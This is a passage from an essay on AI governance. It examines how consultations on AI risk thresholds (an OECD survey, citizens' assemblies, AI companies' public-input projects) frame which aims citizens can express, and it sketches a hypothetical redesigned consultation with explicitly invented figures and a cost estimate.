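| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The experts rejected the statement that companies alone should set thresholds more firmly than any other in the survey. They also strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds. These results count against the present arrangement, in which developers mostly write their own limits. But they come from specialists, so they don't show what the public would prefer.

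The experts supported taking input from all six sources in the survey, but gave the highest score to academic and research institutions (1.43) and the lowest to the public (0.66). AI companies scored 1.12. Some experts said that people without technical knowledge might have little useful to contribute. That is a fair reason not to ask the public which test best detects a dangerous capability, but they can still say how many successful cyberattacks they would accept in return for better software.

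The answer options also left gaps. None of the five mentioned a referendum or a citizens' assembly, so an expert who wanted voters to decide could only support governments or a panel of stakeholders and hope they would listen to voters. In another question, the options for justifying a risk threshold were expert opinion, limits from other industries, cost-benefit analysis and the risks people seem to accept in everyday life. They did not include asking people what risk they would accept, although other regulators have considered it for decades.

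Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. They never asked the experts whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they say the survey "may have implicitly suggested that thresholds are desirable". Four participants complained that the fixed answers didn't suit people who rejected the survey's assumptions. Others used the comment boxes to question whether thresholds were appropriate, and the paper reports this among the points of disagreement.

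They also tried to correct for the problem by holding a public consultation in which people could answer in their own words. Each of its six questions still took something for granted:

| What the consultation asked | What the question assumes |
|---|---|
| Which publications on AI risk thresholds have you found useful? | Participants have read about thresholds |
| How far are thresholds based on computing power appropriate for reducing risks from advanced AI? | Companies will build advanced AI, and the task is to reduce its risks |
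| How far would other types of threshold be valuable, and which? | The alternative to one threshold is another threshold |
| How can governments or companies set thresholds and measure systems against them? | Someone will set thresholds, and it will be governments or companies |
| What requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold? | Such systems will exist, and people can manage them through requirements |
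| What else should the OECD keep in mind when designing or implementing thresholds? | The OECD and its partners will go ahead with thresholds |

None of these assumptions is unreasonable in a consultation about thresholds, and a participant could resist them by answering "not at all" to the second question or by writing under the fifth that companies must delete any system over the limit. The citizen who thinks no company should sell the network-breaking tool could say so under the last question. Her reply would then depend on how the two analysts sorted it. Their main topics were the merits of computing thresholds, other kinds of threshold, ways of setting them, and what governments should do when a system exceeds one. An objection to the whole approach doesn't fit well under any of these topics.

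The OECD advertised the public consultation on its own AI website, by email and on LinkedIn, and 45 people replied. At least three of them had also answered the expert survey. The respondents recommended 79 publications and other resources, most often the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. Schuett therefore received his own work back as public input, though nobody had arranged this. A consultation that opens by asking people what they have read about thresholds will mostly attract those who have read about them, and there were few papers for them to name.

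### Citizens' assemblies with a fixed target

A minipublic avoids this kind of self-selection by choosing its members by lot, and it gives them time to hear evidence, but the organiser can still fix the aim. In 2019 the French government asked 150 people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The following year, six committees of the House of Commons asked 108 people how Britain should meet its target of net zero emissions by 2050. Neither group was asked to decide whether the target was right, although the protest group Extinction Rebellion had demanded that Britain reach net zero by 2025 and other people thought 2050 was too soon.

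This seems to reverse Christiano's scheme, with politicians setting the aim and citizens finding the means. One defence is that Parliament had voted for the 2050 target, so people who disliked it could try to elect a different Parliament. Another is that the citizens still had to weigh cheap flights against fairness to people who rarely fly, and jobs in one region against clean air in another. In making these trade-offs, they were choosing aims within the limit that Parliament had set.

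They also had some freedom to go beyond the options they were given. The French organisers chose most of the speakers, but members could ask to hear others and wrote proposals of their own. One proposal was to make the severe destruction of nature a crime, which a search for the cheapest way to cut emissions by 40% would not have produced. The British members worked more with options that expert advisers had prepared, but they could add conditions and further recommendations.

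### Public input run by AI companies

AI companies have run similar exercises with narrower questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI, because Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. The organisers wrote the first statements. Participants added their own, bringing the total to 1,127 statements, and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that won broad support.

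Participants could add options more easily here than in the OECD's survey or the British assembly. Anyone with an unusual view could type it in, and strangers could then vote for it. But the remit covered how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or how much danger it should be allowed to impose on others. Someone could have typed that the company should stop building such models, but that makes no sense as a rule for a chatbot, and the organisers removed statements they considered irrelevant.

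Meta held a different kind of exercise the same year with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in four countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave, questioned experts, and rated a list of proposals before and after. Because everyone rates the same proposals twice, this method is better than Anthropic's at measuring how discussion changes people's minds, but worse at finding proposals the list left out.

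An organiser has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and neither company was wrong to choose as it did. The more important difference from the climate assemblies is that elected politicians had set the climate targets, whereas the companies set the scope of their own consultations. Voters who think the public was asked the wrong question can vote against the politicians responsible, but they have no vote over the companies.

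Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a government-backed council of 100 Americans, selected at random for two-year terms, who would choose three constitutions for AI models. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The council would have more power than the participants in Anthropic's project because federal contracts would depend on its decision.

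Its members would select constitutions but not draft them. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidates, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, would check each one for missing parts and undue risks. Before starting, members would spend three months learning about AI from materials that experts in government and industry had compiled.

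The signature rule is the most useful part of this design for someone whose aim is missing, because it lets her submit a proposal without going through a company. Collecting the signatures is demanding, though, and an AI company needs none. Even if she succeeded, she would have to express her aim as a constitution for a model. A person who thinks the government should not buy such models until they are safer would have nothing to submit, and a council member who agreed with her would still have to pick three. The training materials could make this limit seem natural, since experts from AI companies are unlikely to spend much of the three months on the case for buying nothing.

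Frazier recognizes that consultations can become token exercises, and he mentions an earlier attempt at Meta that failed. When the company was still called Facebook, it let users vote on changes to some of its policies, and he says that low turnout doomed the effort. The rules also contributed a good deal to the failure, because a vote was binding only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012, Facebook asked users whether to abolish the voting system itself. Almost nine in ten voters wanted to keep it, but only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, so the result wasn't binding and Facebook abolished the system.

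## Designing advice that leaves the aims open

Facebook wrote the rule for when its users' vote was binding, which let it overrule them, so a remedy for framing has to address more than wording. Most of the proposed remedies come from philosophers and social scientists who study how experts advise governments. They disagree about who is best placed to notice a missing aim, but several share Kurtulmuş's view that institutions must take responsibility for some of what people usually leave to an expert's conscience.

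One can test each remedy on the example of the AI company that asks the public whether its safeguards should block 95%, 99% or 99.9% of harmful requests. None of these answers fits the view of a citizen who thinks no private company should sell the tool.

### Advisers who widen the choice

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice to the policy she favours, with the honest broker, who tries to widen the choice or at least make clear what it includes. An honest broker working for the AI company would add options such as selling only to vetted firms, giving the tool to a public agency and selling it to nobody.

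The broker needs a lot of imagination to do this. She could add 90%, 97% and 99.5% to the list and sincerely believe that she had widened it. She also can't leave every value judgement to the people she advises, because scientific work involves so many judgements, many of them technical, that scientists could never hand them all over. Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown made this objection in 2017, and Bschir and Lohse (2025) endorse it in *On Elephants and Octopuses*. For example, an engineer has to decide what counts as a break-in before estimating how many there would be under each option.

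Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, turn their idea of scientists as mapmakers into a procedure:

1. Researchers and the people affected define the problem together, and explore several definitions if they disagree.
2. They trace several pathways, each of which combines aims with means, and work out the side effects as well as the intended ones.
3. The public debates the pathways, and policymakers choose.
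4. Researchers later check what happened, and the next round starts from their findings.

People can revise their aims at the second step, much as Dewey recommended. They may find that an aim was too vague, that achieving it would mean giving up too much, or that they had overlooked another aim. For example, a map of the "sell to anyone" option might show that hospitals would come to depend on the tool, and people would then have to add another aim, keeping hospitals running.

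The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the method to some extent in its 2014 report on cutting emissions, which explored what different levels of ambition would involve instead of recommending one. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that nobody can map every pathway, and they quote Schattschneider's warning about the power to define the alternatives as an objection to their own method. They want policymakers and other stakeholders to help choose the pathways, which should reflect several disputed aims. This works for aims that have an organised group behind them. The citizen in the example has no group, so she would depend on someone invited to the meeting agreeing with her.

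### Using the public's values in the analysis

Readers can also miss an aim that is built into a number. Andrew Schroeder's *Democratic Values* describes a famous 1996 study of global health, which reported that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden. The researchers had given more weight to health lost in the middle years of life than in infancy or old age, and less weight to losses further in the future. Without those two choices, the figure drops to 5.6%.

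The researchers had acknowledged both choices, but Schroeder thinks disclosure often does little good. He counts more than ten value judgements that affected the study's results, and no ordinary reader could work out how they interact. He proposes that scientists base their headline results on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives. A minipublic, a referendum or a survey could determine what those values are. Scientists could then publish a second analysis based on other values.

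If the AI company did this, it might learn that people care more about attacks on hospitals than on banks, and give hospital attacks more weight in its estimates. That would restore an aim that its risk measure had left out, though it would not add an option to the list.

The proposal also leaves minorities less able to avoid risks that the majority accepts when those risks come from AI. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health, and a study that uses the majority's values to declare a pesticide safe. He thinks Sally should accept the finding as a basis for the law but may still refuse to use the pesticide in her own garden. Someone who is unusually cautious about cyberattacks can't opt out in this way, because criminals can use an AI model to attack her hospital whether or not she buys it herself.

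Before scientists used the public's values, Schroeder would "filter" out politically illegitimate ones, such as racist values, and "launder" those that rest on false beliefs. Whoever does the filtering can remove one of the public's aims. Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* criticises a later version of the proposal for assuming that scientists are better than the public at judging which values are compatible with democracy, when history often suggests the reverse.

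Hilligardt, in *Science as Public Service*, doubts that every value judgement in science needs the public's approval. She compares scientists to civil servants, who must constantly interpret vague instructions. For her, the test is whether the institution does the job society gave it, respects the principles of public service and faces suitable limits on its power. If it does, its scientists may sometimes go against what the public says it wants. This is a plausible defence of the value judgements a regulator's staff make, but it doesn't cover an AI developer's, because Hilligardt explicitly excludes commercial research.

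### Several committees or one

In 2021 a committee of medical experts advised the British government against vaccinating healthy adolescents for Covid-19. It concentrated on the direct health benefits to the adolescents and left out others, such as less time in isolation and less spread of the virus. Ministers went ahead with vaccination. *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* (2025) argues that the dispute was less about science than about which benefits should count and for whom.

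The philosopher Stephen John thinks the ministers were entitled to weigh the values differently. He also doubts that scientists can replace their values with the public's, as Schroeder wants, because each discipline's values are tied to its methods, and scientists who tried to change the values might do worse science. In "Weber's Elephant" (2025), he proposes that governments consult several groups of experts, each of which makes a recommendation based on its own values. He compares them to the blind men in the fable who each touch a different part of an elephant. Politicians then decide whose priorities to follow.

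Bschir and Lohse agree that advisers should have different values but want them to argue with each other before they report. They compare the problem to an octopus that changes shape depending on who is looking at it, so the experts may not even be describing the same thing. An epidemic modeller, for example, may not notice that her model leaves out intensive care beds until a hospital doctor asks about them. The experts would report as one panel but would not have to agree on values. They would present two or more scenarios and state the priorities behind each.

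A minister would find such a report easier to use than conflicting recommendations, and harder to cherry-pick. But the panel can't develop every scenario, so it could drop an aim in private before the minister saw anything. John's committees keep their disagreements visible, which Moore and MacKenzie think improves expert advice. The joint panel could get much of this benefit by publishing the scenarios it dropped. Neither design helps a citizen whose aim no expert shares, and in both somebody has to appoint the experts.

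### Rival experts before a jury

Zeynep Pamuk would let citizens decide after hearing experts argue. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she revives the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for a "science court". Kantrowitz wanted scientists to settle the facts first and leave values for later, but Pamuk doesn't think the two can be separated this way. In an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she describes a court that considers a policy question, such as whether a lockdown should be strict. Scientists on opposing sides question each other, and a randomly selected jury chooses between the two positions.

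Pamuk's main example is the early American advice against wearing masks during the pandemic. Scientists disagreed in private, but officials presented a united front, and the public found it hard to trust the officials when they changed their minds. A science court would have revealed the disagreement. She concedes that the court would need a public that knows more science, though jurors wouldn't have to become experts.

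A weakness of this format, even with better-informed jurors, is that whoever chooses the two positions still frames the decision. If the two sides argued for 95% and 99.9%, each would expose the other's bad estimates, but neither would have a reason to ask whether the company should sell the tool at all.

In *Politics and expertise*, a short article about the book, Pamuk traces the problem further back, to existing research, which largely determines which policies look feasible. An option that nobody has studied therefore starts at a disadvantage. If the company has spent years testing safeguards and nobody has worked out how a public agency could run the tool, public operation will look less feasible. Pamuk wants the public to have more say in research priorities, and she would give out some research money by lottery so that unconventional work has a chance. She also defends a democratic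 right to withdraw funding from very dangerous research, though this would have little effect on AI companies that fund their own research.

### Holding experts to account

Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, start from the problem that laypeople must rely on experts whose reasoning they can't check. They propose three sets of mechanisms:

- Rules for experts' behaviour, such as publishing the material they used, reviewing their past performance and not reappointing those who have a stake in the question.
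- Reviews of their judgements by other experts, officials, legislators and the public, who can ask them to explain their assumptions and say what they don't know.
- Better conditions for their work, above all teams that include different disciplines and points of view.

They compared these with the European Commission's rules on expert advice and found many similar provisions already in place, at least on paper. The Commission stresses a diversity of views mainly for contested or uncertain questions, while Holst and Molander want it in ordinary cases too.

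A company that followed the rule about conflicts of interest could not let its own engineers write the consultation. But these mechanisms exist mainly to make advice accurate, so they uncover a missing aim only if a reviewer happens to ask about it. Holst and Molander also warn that laypeople may defer to experts without examining their arguments, and that experts sometimes reason worse in public.

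The remedies catch different omissions:

| Remedy | An option the framer disliked | An aim hidden in a risk measure | An aim no expert holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest broker | Yes, if she is fair to views she rejects | Only if she checks the measures too | Unlikely |
| Map of pathways | Yes, if someone involved asks for it | Often, because it shows many effects | Only if a stakeholder raises it |
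| Democratic values | No | Yes, for widely held aims | Only in how researchers weigh results |
| Separate committees | Yes, if one committee favours it | Often, when committees disagree | No |
| Joint panel | Yes, unless the panel drops it | Often, when members question each other | No |
| Science court | Only if it is one of the two positions | Yes, if the two sides disagree about it | No |
| Accountability | Sometimes | Yes, if reviewers ask | Only if laypeople take part |

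The last column is the weakest because most of these designs consult citizens only after experts have started work, if at all. A better design would ask citizens for their aims first.

### Grading citizens' authority

Asking first achieves little if the company can ignore the answer. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade how much power an AI company or a government has handed over, from L0 to L5. They borrowed the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The last column below follows from their definitions, though they spell it out only for some levels:

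| Level | What the democratic process does | Who sets the question |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company |
| L1 | Makes recommendations that the company can interpret as it likes | The company |
| L2 | Writes a rule that applies unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance | The company |
| L3 | Writes a rule that the company can't veto, if it is feasible and within the remit | The company |
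| L4 | Does the same, but starts automatically, for example before every major release | The company, which fixes the subject and the trigger in advance |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | The democratic system, within its subject area |

One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, is at L4 for individual posts because its rulings bind the company, but at L1 for general policy, where it only advises. Ovadya and colleagues add that the board wasn't designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't by itself make a process democratic. They rate the quality of a process separately, asking among other things whether both the people who propose decisions and the people who make them are representative.

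They place Anthropic's exercise on chatbot rules at about L1. A promise to adopt the results would have raised it to L3 without widening its narrow remit. Someone whose aim is missing might do better at L1 with an open question than at L3 with a closed one, because she could at least put her aim on the record. The power to set the question passes to someone else only at L5.

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for handing over a decision when it affects outsiders, when they can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are serious enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

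### Rebuilding a consultation question

In a public consultation, the OECD asked how far thresholds based on computing power are appropriate for reducing the risks of advanced AI. These thresholds apply special rules to any model whose training takes more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶ in California's law. They are convenient because companies can estimate the number before training, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing.

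A redesigned consultation could borrow from most of the remedies above. The version below is hypothetical, and would take five stages.

**Ask for aims.** The organiser chooses 100 citizens by lot and invites anyone else to reply online. The first question doesn't mention thresholds. It asks, "What should rules on advanced AI achieve or prevent, and what would you give up for that?" Two people sort the answers independently, and everyone who replied can check where their answer went and object. Suppose four aims emerge:

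- getting new medicines and other benefits as soon as possible
- having the fewest deaths overall
- making a catastrophe as unlikely as possible
- keeping the most powerful models out of private hands

**Rival experts draft the options.** Two teams work on each aim and question each other in front of the panel. Nobody with a financial stake in the result can join a team. For the second aim, one team proposes that outsiders test every model above the computing threshold, and the other proposes requiring a licence for those models. The original question is now a factual one for the teams: does computing power identify the models that each rule should cover?

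**Show the results under several measures.** A contributor to Research on Research Institute's *Illuminating neglected uncertainties* reports never having met a policy model whose conclusions did not depend on its framing and boundaries. The panel therefore sees more than one measure. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Option | Deaths a year caused by AI | Deaths a year from waiting for medicines | Total | Chance a year of over 1,000 deaths at once | Private companies may run the most powerful models |
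|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own rules | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Outside tests above the threshold | 40 | 5 | 45 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Licence above the threshold | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Public agency only above the threshold | 15 | 60 | 75 | 0.1% | No |
| No models above the threshold | 5 | 100 | 105 | 0.01% | No |

Each aim favours a different row. Companies' own rules bring medicines soonest, outside tests lead to the fewest deaths overall, and having no models above the threshold makes a catastrophe least likely. Of the options that keep powerful models out of private hands, the public agency leads to the fewest deaths. The licence is not the best for any single aim, but it halves the chance of a catastrophe compared with outside tests, with five more deaths a year. A panel that saw only the total would probably have chosen the tests without discussing this trade-off.

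The citizen who opposes private control can also see that her aim would lead to about 30 more deaths a year than outside tests would. She may still prefer it, or she may change her mind, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch would hope. A real table would need ranges instead of single figures, and both teams' estimates wherever they disagreed.

The organiser announces the default, which is what will happen if no option wins. To keep a lax default from favouring a weak proposal, the panel votes at its first meeting on a temporary rule, such as outside tests for new models until the process ends. The OECD couldn't impose this rule, so a government would have to promise in advance to impose it.

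**People can add and reject options.** Halfway through, any three panel members, or 10,000 people signing a petition, can add an option. The teams must then estimate its effects, as they did for the other options. At the end, the panel compares every option with every other, so that an early vote can't eliminate a popular option, as one did in the small flying club. Members can also reject all the options and say why. The organiser publishes a list of everything that was dropped, with reasons.

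The process would be at L1 if the government only promised to read the result. It would reach L2 if the government agreed to either carry out the panel's choice or veto it through a procedure published beforehand.

### What it would cost

The whole process could take about six months. The panel would meet for four weekends, with time between them for the teams to work. A rough budget, on assumed daily rates, would be:

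| People | Working days | Assumed cost per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 panel members for 8 days, including travel | 800 | $500 | $400,000 |
| 24 experts drafting options for 20 days each | 480 | $1,000 | $480,000 |
| 4 analysts checking the estimates for 30 days each | 120 | $1,000 | $120,000 |
| 5 organisers for six months and 12 facilitators for 8 days | about 720 | $500 | $360,000 |
| Total | about 2,120 | | $1.36 million |

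A government could afford this for a major decision, though not for every change to a technical rule. Each additional aim would need two more teams and add 120 expert days, or $120,000.

Specialists would be harder to find than money. The process needs 28 of them, more than the 22 who attended the workshop on AI risk modelling that Jackson and colleagues drew on. Many people with the right knowledge work for AI companies, and the rule on financial stakes would exclude them from the teams. These people could still give evidence, and the teams would need the companies' test results anyway.

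An organiser with no budget could still make two of the changes. The OECD could have put an open question about aims at the start of its online form and asked at the end which options were missing. Reading the answers would have taken only a little more time.

### Someone must frame the redesign too

The organiser of the new process decides how to word the first question, how to choose the panel and who sorts the answers. A second body could check those decisions, but somebody would have to write its instructions too, and if every framer needs another to check her, the checking never ends.

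No process is neutral, then, but some are better than others. Asking an open question and letting people add options gives a framer much less control over the result than fixing a list of three percentages, which excludes every other answer. It also lets people undo some of her mistakes without her permission. So the regress can end without a perfectly neutral framer, as long as someone else can notice an omission and correct it in time.

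The rule for adding options still excludes some people. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random panel of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least three people who hold it, enough to add an option. If only 2% hold it, the chance falls to 32%. Members can persuade each other, and outsiders can use the petition, but the options may still omit the aim of a small, badly organised minority. Requiring only one member would help such minorities but give the teams more options to assess.

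At L5, Ovadya and colleagues would go further and let the democratic system change its own procedures, with different bodies checking each other. Someone would still have to write the first version of those procedures, but the citizens who lived under them could then amend them, which the OECD's respondents and Facebook's users could not do.

### Citizens may choose incoherent or infeasible aims

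A panel member may want medicines without any delay and also the lowest possible chance of a catastrophe, but no row in the table offers both. An official should show her the conflict and let her decide which aim matters more, rather than delete her answer as confused. Experts can help her see the conflict without making the decision for her. Holst and Molander argue that some people are better than others at spotting where values conflict and working out what those values imply, and that one can accept this while treating everyone as an equal.

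A panel of consistent members can still vote inconsistently. Its votes may form the kind of cycle that Romer and Rosenthal described, with tests beating a licence, a licence beating a public agency, and a public agency beating tests. If the panel compared every pair, it would at least discover the cycle. It could then report that these three options beat the rest, and leave the final choice among them to elected legislators.

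Some aims will not be achievable yet. If members want a worldwide ban, for instance, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree. The teams should keep that option in the table, say who would have to change their mind, and add the closest measure one country could take alone. They should drop an aim only when a factual limit rules it out, and publish the reason.

Christiano does not, however, let citizens choose aims that violate basic rights. A court is a better choice than the organiser to apply that limit, because it has to publish its reasons and people can appeal.

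### AI development may outrun the process

OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold to declaring that it had, and Anthropic delayed training for six weeks in total. A six-month panel that began work when either company raised the alarm would have reported long after the decision.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be, especially if people invest in better ones. They accept that an emergency is a reason not to hand over more power. But they think an L4 process could help when urgent decisions come up regularly, since everyone would know in advance what starts it and what it must decide.

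The redesign could also let experts update technical rules without reopening the question of aims each time. Once the panel has settled how many deaths the country would accept in return for earlier medicines, experts can adjust the computing threshold whenever engineers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. The panel needs to meet again only when a new model raises a trade-off it hasn't considered, and members who already know the subject could settle it in a weekend or two.

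Until the panel decides, a company or regulator could tighten a limit but not loosen one. This rule favours people who fear a catastrophe over patients waiting for a medicine, so the panel should approve it before it takes effect and review each emergency limit within a few weeks.

Some people worry less about the timetable than about losing a race with undemocratic countries. Ovadya and colleagues answer that governing AI democratically demonstrates the values these people want to protect, and that better decisions may speed up innovation. The first point won't reassure someone who thinks her country will lose the race and, as a result, its democracy. She has a serious argument against the slower options in the table, which she could present to the panel under the redesign. A team would then have to estimate how much of a lead the country would give up under each option.
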